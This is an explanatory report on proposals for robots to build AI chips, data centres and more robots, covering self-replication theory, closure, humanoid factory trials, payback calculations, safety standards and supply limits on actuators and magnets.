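# Robots in the AI hardware supply chain and the prospect of self-expanding production

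## What is proposed and how the AI supply chain works

In self-expanding production, machines make and install all the machines needed to expand it, with little or no human labour. For most of its history, the idea interested mainly mathematicians and those engineers who wanted to build industry on the Moon. People now discuss it for use on Earth because artificial intelligence (AI) needs enormous quantities of hardware, and several technology leaders suggest that robots could make that hardware and more robots.

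The best-known version is one sentence by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) supposes that people make the first million humanoid robots (general-purpose robots with a roughly human shape) in the ordinary way. Those robots then run the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories. They build more robots, which build more chip factories and data centres, and progress speeds up. Altman presents this as a hypothetical, gives no costs and does not say which stage the robots would take over first, though elsewhere in the essay he writes that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. He also concludes that once the production of data centres is automatic, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity.

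Altman returned to the theme in October 2025, speaking by video link at the Gitex technology fair in Dubai. Dayanand (2025), in *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*, quotes him as saying, "Data centres that can build other data centres aren't that far off." In June he had qualified the same remark with "in some sense". The report also describes systems that grow "without human supervision", but that phrase is the reporter's.

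### From the data centre back to the ore

Altman's list of tasks passes quickly over a very long chain. It is easiest to follow from the finished end.

An AI data centre is a hall full of computers with a very large electricity supply and cooling system. The largest centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so the supply chain includes substations, transformers, switchgear, backup generators and sometimes a dedicated power station. People do nearly all of the construction. They grade the site, pour concrete, erect steel, pull cable, weld pipe and test everything before the computers enter service. A small staff then runs the centre and replaces failed components.

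The computers are servers stacked in steel cabinets called racks. An AI server contains several accelerators (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), memory, network links and power supplies. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble servers and racks. Machines place and solder the small components on the circuit boards, while people fit the boards into cases, route cables, connect coolant hoses and find faults.

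An accelerator consists of processor dies and stacks of memory placed side by side on a shared base. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the dies. Each die is made in a chip factory, or fab, where it starts as a pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A wafer takes months to go through many hundreds of steps. Automatic vehicles carry it from machine to machine, so hardly anyone touches it. The people in a fab maintain the machines, adjust the process and work out why a batch has failed. Building the fab is a construction job on the scale of a large power plant.

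The fab's machines come from a few specialist firms. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. Their manufacture bears little resemblance to a production line, because skilled technicians assemble the machines in small numbers, take them apart for shipping, and rebuild and align them at the customer's site.

The materials come from further back in the chain: purified silicon, copper, speciality gases and acids, plus the steel, cement and aluminium in the buildings. Refineries and chemical plants mostly run under automatic control. Operators watch the process and take samples, and maintenance crews do the heavy physical work when a plant shuts down for repair. The chain begins at quartz quarries, copper mines and other extraction sites, where people drill, blast, drive and, above all, fix equipment. Some large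 mines already use driverless trucks.

The AI supply chain loops back on itself, so the word "chain" is slightly misleading. Mining equipment, for example, contains steel and chips, which are made from mined materials. A lithography machine contains thousands of precision parts made by machine tools, which also have to be manufactured. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes automating "the machines that make the machines that make the EUV machines". The robots would depend on the same supply chain, since each one needs chips, motors, magnets and a battery.

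### Machines that copy themselves

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine might reproduce. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, floating in a sea of spare parts. Following instructions on the tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the rest together until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

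The copying step answers an old objection that a machine with a complete description of itself would also have to contain a description of that description, and so on for ever. The machine avoids this regress because it only has to duplicate the tape. Von Neumann later proved formally that self-reproduction is possible in a mathematical model, a grid of cells in which each cell takes one of 29 states depending on its own state and those of its four neighbours. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that the spare-parts machine is incomplete as an account of industry, because its parts are free and ready-made.

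That NASA report describes a 1980 summer study in which a team at the University of Santa Clara tried to fill the gap by designing a lunar factory. The factory would start from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Mining robots would strip the soil, chemical plants would separate it into useful elements, casting and laser-cutting machines would turn these into parts, and robots would assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could produce its own mass in a year, without deriving that figure from a detailed design, and called its numbers crude estimates. If the first of ten working years is spent setting up, and every unit makes one copy of itself in each of the other nine, the result is 512 units with a combined output of 51,200 tonnes a year.

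### Closure and doubling time

The study's most useful legacy is the idea of closure, the share of its own parts, materials and work that a production system supplies itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same project, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has to handle every material it is made of, power itself, and control its own operations. For parts, they also ask whether the factory can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, counts a system as fully closed only if it also makes all the tools that make its parts.

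This need not go on forever. Suppose that producing each part on the list requires, on average, *r* new parts. The full list is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + … times as long as the original. If *r* is below 1, the sum converges to 1/(1 − *r*), so an *r* of 0.5 doubles the list and an *r* of 0.9 makes it ten times as long. If *r* is 1 or more, the list grows without limit and no finite factory can close.

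Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had put attainable closure at 90–96%. Engineers called the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts". These were light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team thought full closure was possible in principle but expected partial closure to make more sense at first. Its calculations are consistent with that expectation. Exceeding 90% closure in raw materials would require processing between 2 and 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% would require 45 kg for a design restricted to 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. The mass budget also allowed roughly three tonnes for making electronics, while one modern EUV machine weighs more than the whole seed.

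Doubling time is how long a quantity, such as output or the number of robots, takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g* it equals 0.693/*g*, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and at 100% a year in a little over eight months. In a variant of the lunar plan, all finished units cooperate on the next copy, which amounts to continuous growth at 100% a year. After ten working years this produces 12,367 units, compared with 512 in the original plan.

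A 100-tonne system that doubles every year and makes 95% of its own parts by weight adds 100 tonnes in its first year, of which it buys in 5. In its tenth year it adds 51,200 tonnes and buys in 2,560. The outside supply therefore has to double every year too. If suppliers can never deliver more than 5 tonnes a year, the system can add at most 100 tonnes a year, and its growth becomes linear instead of exponential. Higher closure only postpones this limit. At 99%, the same 5 tonnes supports 500 tonnes of growth a year, but a system that doubles annually reaches that limit just 2.3 years later.

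*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry and finds the same problem. Nearly full closure is far easier than full closure because chip-making needs heavy, expensive equipment, so the plan imports chips at the start. In its model, the industry grows so much within a few decades that even launching the chips becomes too expensive, and robots have to build lithography machines on the Moon.

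On Earth, missing parts can be bought rather than launched by rocket, and the world economy that supplies them is huge compared with anything a young robot workforce would want. Partial closure could therefore support a lot of expansion. But measuring closure by weight makes the AI case look easier than it is, because chips are a tiny fraction of a data centre's mass and are also what the loop is supposed to multiply. Altman's robots would have to produce the chips, which the lunar planners were content to ship in as "vitamins".

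### Help, labour and expansion

The world economy, with people included, already achieves closure because it makes all the machines used to make its machines. The NASA team remarked that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". The robot proposal changes who does the work, and discussions of it often conflate three claims of very different strength.

The modest claim is that robots help at some stages of the supply chain, which they already do. OpenAI's near-term robot plans fit this claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots but aims for everyone having a personal robot*, the company closed its robotics division in 2020, has been rebuilding it since January 2025, and wants its first robots to help specialists build infrastructure. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* relays an August 2026 interview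 with TIME, which reported that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots. This commits OpenAI to a product but leaves open how much of a supply chain that product could run.

A much stronger claim is that robots do all the labour. A plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced in 1980, in which robots would make other robots, shows the gap between the two claims. As Freitas and Zachary describe the plan, the plant would need 100 supervisors in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output. But if production of that kind doubled every year, so would the number of people it needs. Human labour is in this respect like any other vitamin part, which the system needs but cannot make for itself. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots construct robots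 have never existed outside fiction. That seems too sweeping if it covers plants like Fanuc's, but about right if it means factories that need no people at all.

A supply chain with no human workers could run for decades at a constant size. To expand without people, it would also have to find new ore, land and power, build new fabs, and build the factories that equip them, all faster than the old plant wears out. Someone would also have to choose to spend the output on growth instead of selling it. Altman's sentence depends on expansion without people, so a robot that does well at one workstation is weak evidence for it.

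### Which feedback loop this is

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops that could drive an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes very rapid. This distinction helps place the proposal among other ideas about runaway AI progress. They also give estimates, which they call very rough, of the room for progress, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency).

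| Feedback loop | What AI and robots do | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and processes | Many months, to refit fabs and print new chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Mine, transport, build fabs and run them | Years, to build fabs | about 80% | about 5 with energy captured on Earth |

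Altman's essay touches separately on the software loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. His robots belong to chip production, where they would make more chips, of whatever design, and more buildings to house them. The loops feed one another, since extra chips can train better AI, which can then design better robots.

Davidson and colleagues give chip production, the slowest of the three loops, the highest chance of acceleration, at 80%. By acceleration they mean that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many things, so chip production starts at the break-even point, and any improvement in the robots pushes it past that point. For software and chip design, acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The argument is sound on its assumptions, but it sets aside scarce resources, regulation and conflict. It also assumes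 full closure, meaning that robots can already build every kind of physical capital they need. The 80% applies only after robots reach full closure and doesn't include the chance that they never do. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip production last of the three, because the work is so varied and robotics has been a relatively slow part of AI.

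## What humanoid robots can do in a factory

The humanoid robots of 2026 fall far short of the full closure that Davidson and colleagues assume. They do a few simple jobs, mostly in car factories and mostly as trials. Nearly all the performance figures come from the robots' makers.

### From camera to motor

A humanoid robot repeats a short cycle many times a second. Cameras record the scene, sensors in the joints measure the angle of each limb, and sensors in the soles of the feet measure how the robot's weight is shifting. An onboard computer then works out the next movement and sends commands to the electric motors in the joints. The Walker S3, an industrial humanoid that the Chinese company UBTech launched in November 2026, has nine cameras and 51 axes of movement, according to Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người Walker S3 thay pin trong 30 giây*.

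A robot foundation model works out the robot's next movement. It is a neural network that has learned to do many tasks, often with many different robot bodies. The Walker S3 uses a type called a vision-language-action model. It turns spoken or written instructions and camera images directly into movement (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*). With older industrial robots, an engineer has to program every motion in advance.

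Balance is largely a separate problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that most humanoids balance using a decades-old method, in which they sense the forces under their feet and use powerful motors to push back when they start to tip. The larger companies seem to have added reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to this method.

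The foundation model learns mainly by imitation. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, using a virtual-reality headset or a second pair of robot arms, while the system records the camera footage and joint movements. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes trainers recording a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Some robots may need fewer examples. BMWBlog reports that 20 demonstrations are enough to teach a task to AEON, a humanoid made by Hexagon Robotics in Zürich.

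Video of people at work is much cheaper to collect. Brooks cites a press report that Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Figure, a Californian robot maker, has announced that it will also train its robots on first-person video. The makers hope that movements will transfer easily from person to robot because their bodies are roughly the same. But a video doesn't record how hard the hand pressed or what the robot's motors would have to do.

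Robots can also practise in simulation, where a fall does no damage. But simulators often fail to reproduce the complexity of the physical world and favour situations that their builders have prepared for, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Developers therefore still need plenty of real data to calibrate them.

Real-world robot data is scarce. Stanford University puts the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes, each a complete record of what a robot saw and did during one task. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An episode contains far more information than a token, so the gap in information is smaller than the gap in counts, and companies may have larger private datasets. Even so, robot developers have no source of data comparable to the internet's supply of text.

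Imitation also makes it hard to recover from mistakes. Most demonstrations show the task going well, so when a part slips or arrives at an odd angle, the robot faces a scene unlike anything in its training. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and one error leads to another. Trainers can record recoveries too, but many things can go wrong in a factory. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that an unfamiliar part or position is enough to make a humanoid slow down or stop. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese maker Unitree, admitted in August 2026 that his company's robots are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for every new task (Fortune, 2026).

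### Results from car factories

The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Workers there take sheet-metal parts from racks and place them on a fixture, and conventional robot arms then weld them. Figure's second-generation robot, Figure 02, took over the loading. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that during an 11-month deployment, Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives almost identical totals, which makes them more credible, although BMW was a partner in the trial and so not an independent source.

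The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about 25 weeks of work. Each load consists of three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, an average of one every 150 seconds. The job required a full cycle in 84 seconds, and a robot that kept to that pace without a break would have finished in 700 hours. The other 550 hours could reflect slow work, waiting for the line, or both, and Figure does not break them down. Centrum.cz notes that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons between humanoids and people, so the BMW figures are better evidence of endurance than of speed.

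Figure also aimed for correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no interventions, which it defines as times when a person has to pause or reset the robot, but it doesn't report the result for either target. It does report that the forearm failed more often than any other part, so the next model has simpler wrist electronics. Figure doesn't give the number of robots, but *BMW Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, reports one robot doing one well-defined job at one station.

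The successor, Figure 03, has a harder task. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that the robot would pick unsorted parts out of large containers at Spartanburg and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. The announcement contains no performance figures. BMW is also testing AEON, a robot with wheels instead of feet, on battery assembly and component production in Leipzig. BMWBlog reported a plan to have two in full production by the end of 2026, but *BMW Aktie* found no confirmation that BMW had done so.

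Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times that the Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech has an incentive to overstate its robot's performance, so the true figure is unlikely to be higher. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTech wants to reach 80% by 2027. The company also says the Walker S3 adapts to new tasks more than 50% better than its predecessor, but Kiến Thức notes that nobody has independently checked this claim.

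Sales are a weak guide to how useful humanoid robots are at this stage. The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* reports orders for the Walker S2 worth more than 800 million yuan. But Tam himself said that manufacturers are rushing to order humanoids because they fear losing out to competitors. A company can buy for that reason long before the robot can match a human worker.

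Other carmakers have published more plans than results. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, ran a pilot with the Atlas robot in October 2025 and plans to put it to work from 2028, according to Centrum.cz. Soha's *Các hãng xe lớn đẩy mạnh ứng dụng robot hình người* reports a target of thousands of robots at Hyundai's electric-vehicle complex in Georgia, where they would first sort parts and later do assembly. Mercedes-Benz is testing the Apollo robot for moving materials around a factory in Berlin. Renault wants to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later, though it calls human dexterity and quick decision-making irreplaceable.

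Nearly all this work is picking up fairly large objects and putting them somewhere else. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, does the same kind of work, carrying plastic bins in warehouses.

### Touch and small parts

Assembly is harder because people do much of it by feel. A worker can tell when a plug has clicked into place or a screw has started to cross-thread, and can find an unseen clip behind a panel. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see and can feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

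A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. According to Brooks, no laboratory has built touch sensing good enough for a task like lighting a match. He also writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most robot hands are still two parallel jaws.

Small parts add to the difficulty because the robot's fingers often hide them from its cameras and because small errors matter more. Holson guesses from videos that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to within 1–3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel but not to handle a connector a few millimetres wide. Figure 02 had to place sheet-metal parts to within 5 mm in two seconds. Its task was easier in other ways, since sheet metal is rigid and easy to see, and the fixture stays in a known place.

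Brooks concludes that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video, however much their makers collect. The companies hope to repeat the success of machine learning with speech, images and text, but Brooks thinks they overlook how much engineers did to prepare that data in ways that suit human perception. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks preserve the position of neighbouring pixels and follow a design inspired by the visual cortex. Language models begin with fragments of words. Touch has no comparable tradition, because nobody has developed a standard way to record, store, transmit or replay it.

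Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing even with the right data. Current methods learn a policy, a rule that goes straight from what the sensors detect to the next action, while people often seem to follow a plan made up of smaller tasks and adjust it by touch. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest, as his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also sold thousands of robots to factories.

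Brooks's evidence about touch is stronger than his analogy with earlier successes, because three cases in which engineers designed the inputs by hand do not prove that a fourth must work the same way. One reader of the essay objected that sceptics had also expected language models to fail, because the models knew words only through other words. The same reader conceded that robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Another suggested that different sensors could replace human touch. Brooks replied that he did not dispute this, only the idea that ordinary cameras are enough.

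Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, doubts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that factories need human-level hands. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is a good argument against treating the human hand as a minimum requirement. However, a person controls the hook, and Binder's case assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. Without such AI, a poor hand is a much bigger handicap.

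Developments in 2026 have not settled the dispute. Figure 03 has tactile sensors and cameras in its palms, so Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticised for relying on vision, is now adding touch, at least in the hardware. UBTech claims that the Walker S3's hand is 22% more precise than the previous one. Success at BMW's new sorting job would be better evidence than either, because the parts arrive in no fixed position. It still would not show whether a robot can fit small connectors or flexible cables, a job that large numbers of people still do in electronics assembly.

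### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder also gives a simple calculation that makes robots look very cheap. If a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it saves $720 a day and pays for itself in about six weeks. Over a year of 8,760 hours it saves $262,800, more than four full-time workers would earn at that rate working about 2,000 hours each.

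For a less perfect robot, the payback time in years is

*P* / [*wH*(*s* − 1/*N*) − *m*]

where *P* is the price, *w* the hourly wage, *H* the hours the robot works each year, *s* its speed as a fraction of a person's, *N* the number of robots that one supervisor looks after, and *m* the yearly cost of upkeep. The table changes Binder's assumptions one after another. It uses half human speed, the top of UBTech's range. Upkeep of $6,000 a year (a fifth of the price) and one supervisor for every ten robots, on the same wage as the workers, are illustrative guesses. None of the cases includes electricity, installation or retraining.

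| Assumptions | Net saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's: human speed, 8,760 hours | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Half human speed | $131,400 | 12 weeks |
| Also running only 60% of the time | $78,840 | 20 weeks |
| Also $6,000 a year for upkeep | $72,840 | 21 weeks |
| Also one supervisor per ten robots | $57,072 | 27 weeks |
| As above, but one ten-hour shift, five days a week | $25,200 | 62 weeks |
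| As in the 27-week case, but one supervisor per two robots | −$6,000 | never |

Relative to Binder's figures, halving the robot's speed adds the most time. Lower running time adds four weeks on its own, while upkeep and light supervision each add less than a week. But once the robot is slow, supervision becomes critical, because the saving depends on the difference between *s* and 1/*N*. A robot that works at half speed and takes up half of someone's time saves no labour. The missing intervention figures from BMW therefore matter more than the number of parts loaded.

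Payback time also depends on the robot's speed. If the robot in the 27-week case worked at 30% of human speed, the bottom of UBTech's range, payback would take about 61 weeks. At UBTech's 80% target, it would take 15.

Batteries are now a minor obstacle to running humanoid robots for long hours. Robotics 24/7's *UBTECH Robotics’ Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities* reports that the Walker S2 changes its own battery in roughly three minutes, and UBTech says the S3 takes 30 seconds. Breakdowns, waiting for parts and a factory's own shift pattern are likely to keep robots idle for far longer.

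A higher price can also change the result. Stanford University gives average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. At that price, with upkeep still a fifth of the price, the 27-week case would lengthen to almost nine years. Few robots of this generation are likely to last that long, and Figure retired its whole Figure 02 fleet after the BMW trial.

Industry estimates are more cautious than Binder's. Soha reports an estimated payback of about two years for Atlas. Centrum.cz cites a study that expects payback in less than 12 months in labour-intensive plants if prices fall to about 1.3 million Czech koruna (roughly $60,000) by the end of the decade. It also notes that nobody has publicly shown a humanoid paying for itself on a factory line. Binder's figure of six weeks is for a future robot that can fully replace a worker, so these estimates don't contradict it, but they do make it a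 poor estimate for any robot on sale today.

### The case for a human shape

The main reason to give a robot a human shape is that factories already have aisles, shelves and handles that fit human bodies. Centrum.cz notes that rebuilding an older plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machine itself. A humanoid could, in principle, take over a job without any building work. It could also do many different jobs, so its maker could produce one design in huge numbers. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced at the volumes of the car industry, since it needs parts similar to a car's: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors.

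However, a simpler machine is usually better for a job that repeats all day. According to Stanford University, legs and complex hands add cost without guaranteeing better performance in material handling and repetitive assembly, two of the main markets for humanoids. Renault already runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots. At Spartanburg, automated transport robots bring nearly all the material to the line and fixed arms do the welding, so Figure 02 filled a gap between existing machines.

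UBTech promotes its own factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, as a place where robots build robots. According to Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți*, the humanoids there load and unload pallets, carry materials and feed the production lines. Final assembly relies on collaborative robot arms (arms designed to work near people), lifting aids and rotating workbenches. This suggests that humanoids are not the better tool for fine assembly, since UBTech would have an obvious reason to use its own humanoids for that work if they were.

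Binder expects production to change once machines do the work. A robot doesn't need to hold a drill in its fingers when an engineer can fix the drill to its arm. Brooks thinks people will keep calling the machines "humanoid" even as they gain wheels, simple grippers and anywhere from one to three arms. The human shape is therefore most valuable in buildings designed for people. In a rapidly expanding supply chain, most factories would be new, and engineers could design them for cheaper machines from the start.

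### Falling and stopping safely

Legs create a safety problem that fixed arms don't have. When a person gets too close to an arm, the controller can stop it, lock its brakes and cut the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If the power goes off, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A safer response might be to kneel or sit down, but that takes time and needs working motors.

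A fall can be violent. Brooks explains that a robot losing its balance pumps energy into its legs to stay upright, and if it falls anyway, the stiff metal legs can swing quickly and hit whatever is in the way. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight and doubles the height its weight falls from, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. The Walker S3 is 1.74 metres tall and weighs 59.3 kg. With its centre of mass about 0.9 metres up, toppling over would release about 520 joules, roughly the same as dropping a 50 kg sack of cement from just over a metre.

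Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He says he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell over and has not gone near a walking one since.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. One part applies to robot makers and the other to the companies that install the robots. It requires them to assess risks, provide reliable stopping functions and protect people nearby, whether by fences, by sensors that slow or stop the robot, or by limits on its speed and force. The 2025 revision updated both parts, but rules written for arms that can stop moving are hard to apply to robots that must keep moving to stay upright. In 2025, a committee was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that actively balance.

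In the meantime, companies can keep humanoids and people apart. A commenter on Brooks's essay who appeared to speak for Agility wrote that separate work areas are an accepted solution throughout robotics, and called 24 months a conservative timetable for an industrial robot that could safely work outside them. Brooks was unconvinced. He also points out that separation weakens the economic case for humanoids, because a space without people could just as well contain a purpose-built machine.

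BMW says that Figure 02 worked safely and that the company involved its occupational safety staff early. Figure 03 has soft components intended to reduce the risk further. But the companies' accounts of the Spartanburg trial include no test measurements of contact force and no record of injuries or near misses. Centrum.cz describes the robot's workplace as prepared and guarded for the task, so the trial is limited evidence of how safe the robot would be among people on an open factory floor.

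## How humanoid robots are made and how fast output can grow

Altman's hypothetical starts with a million humanoids made in the ordinary way. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. At that rate, the first million would take more than 60 years. The report looks at which parts and factories would limit a faster expansion.

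### What is inside a humanoid

The parts for one humanoid typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Most of that money goes on actuators, the units that move the joints. Each one combines an electric motor with gears or a screw, plus the sensors and electronics that control it. The table leaves out wiring, cooling and other small items.

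| Part | Share of parts cost | Some of the suppliers | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan) and Leaderdrive (China) for gears; SKF (Sweden) for screws | Plenty of motors; few makers of precision gears and roller screws; magnets depend on China |
| Sensors | 10–20% | ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot for force sensors | Plenty of cameras; few force and touch sensors |
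| Computer and controls | 10–15% | Nvidia for AI modules; Elmo, Novanta and Synapticon for motor controllers | Enough components, but no standard safety-certified system |
| Frame | 5–10% | Various | No particular shortage |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Plentiful, thanks to electric cars |

The industry's usual long-term target is a parts cost below $20,000 per humanoid. In a $30,000 robot, the actuators alone cost $12,000–18,000. If their price stayed the same, makers would have to cut the cost of everything else by 56–83%, so reaching the target depends on cheaper actuators.

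A robot's joints need gears because an electric motor spins fast with little turning force, while a knee or shoulder has to turn slowly with a lot of force. A reducer, a set of gears between the motor and the joint, trades speed for force. One compact type, the strain wave gear, has a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside, inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, and the plug presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. Each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

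Strain wave gears suit wrists and fingers, where space is tight. Heavily loaded joints, such as those in the thighs, use planetary gearboxes, in which small gears circle a central one, and elbows often use cycloidal reducers. Some joints instead have a planetary roller screw, which converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load, so a small unit can push very hard.

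### Gears, screws and magnets

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids the world could build each year with today's supply of each part. They divide each part's annual output by the number needed for one fairly simple robot. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and the robot needs six gearboxes and four reducers, so either part would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. There are enough torque sensors for 1.25 million, roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million. These figures assume that robot makers get the entire supply and existing customers get none, so the practical limits are lower.

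McKinsey, by contrast, is most worried about roller screws and strain wave gears, and considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale. The rankings differ mainly because Denain and Rivière count current output, while McKinsey looks at how quickly qualified suppliers can increase it. Only a few specialists make roller screws, delivery times are long and substitutes are limited. The more common ball screw has a large market in machine tools, but roller screws have no comparable source of demand to support new factories.

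This shortage looks temporary. Precision gears need tolerances of micrometres, whereas chips need nanometres, and gear factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese manufacturers are already expanding and accepting low margins, and expect gear output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. For now, so few companies buy robot parts that suppliers have little reason to build large factories for them, which keeps the parts expensive.

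Magnets are more of a political problem. Compact, powerful motors need permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey puts China's share at about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. China's export licensing has already disrupted supplies, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said this affected its Optimus humanoid. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) still lists magnets among the robot's unsolved problems in October 2026. The world may make enough servo motors for 4.5 million humanoids, but motor makers outside China can produce their share only while China exports the magnets.

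Dexterous hands would make all these shortages worse. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Optimus and another 50 in its hands, while Denain and Rivière give roughly 50 for each hand. Even by the lower count, the hands have more actuators than the rest of the robot. Denain and Rivière's simple robot needs 12 strain wave gears. If it also needed one for each of 50 hand actuators, the world's annual output of 12 million gears would be enough for fewer than 200,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing production lines might not be able to make them. Simple grippers avoid the problem, and Denain and Rivière think they are good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing. They are less likely to be good enough for the small connectors and flexible cables in AI hardware.

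### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla's plans for Optimus far exceed anything the industry has produced, and it has already missed its early targets. According to Longport, the company originally planned to make 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, but Musk reportedly gave up the first target, mainly because of problems with the hands. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* quotes him describing an internal plan for about 10,000 in a year, of which he expected Tesla to make "several thousand". Tesla has not disclosed how many it built.

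On 21 October 2026, Tesla told shareholders that production had begun on its high-volume line in Fremont, California, and that these were its first production-quality robots. The line is where Tesla used to make the Model S and Model X cars. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla listed Fremont in its "initial ramp" and gave neither an output figure nor a price. To reach 50,000 robots in 2026 from that start, Tesla would have to make about 5,000 a week for the rest of the year.

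iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* is one of the few reports to separate what Tesla has designed from what it has made.

| | Fremont | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1 million a year | 10 million a year |
| Target date | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | None for full output |
| Status in October 2026 | Early production, quantity undisclosed | Factory under construction |

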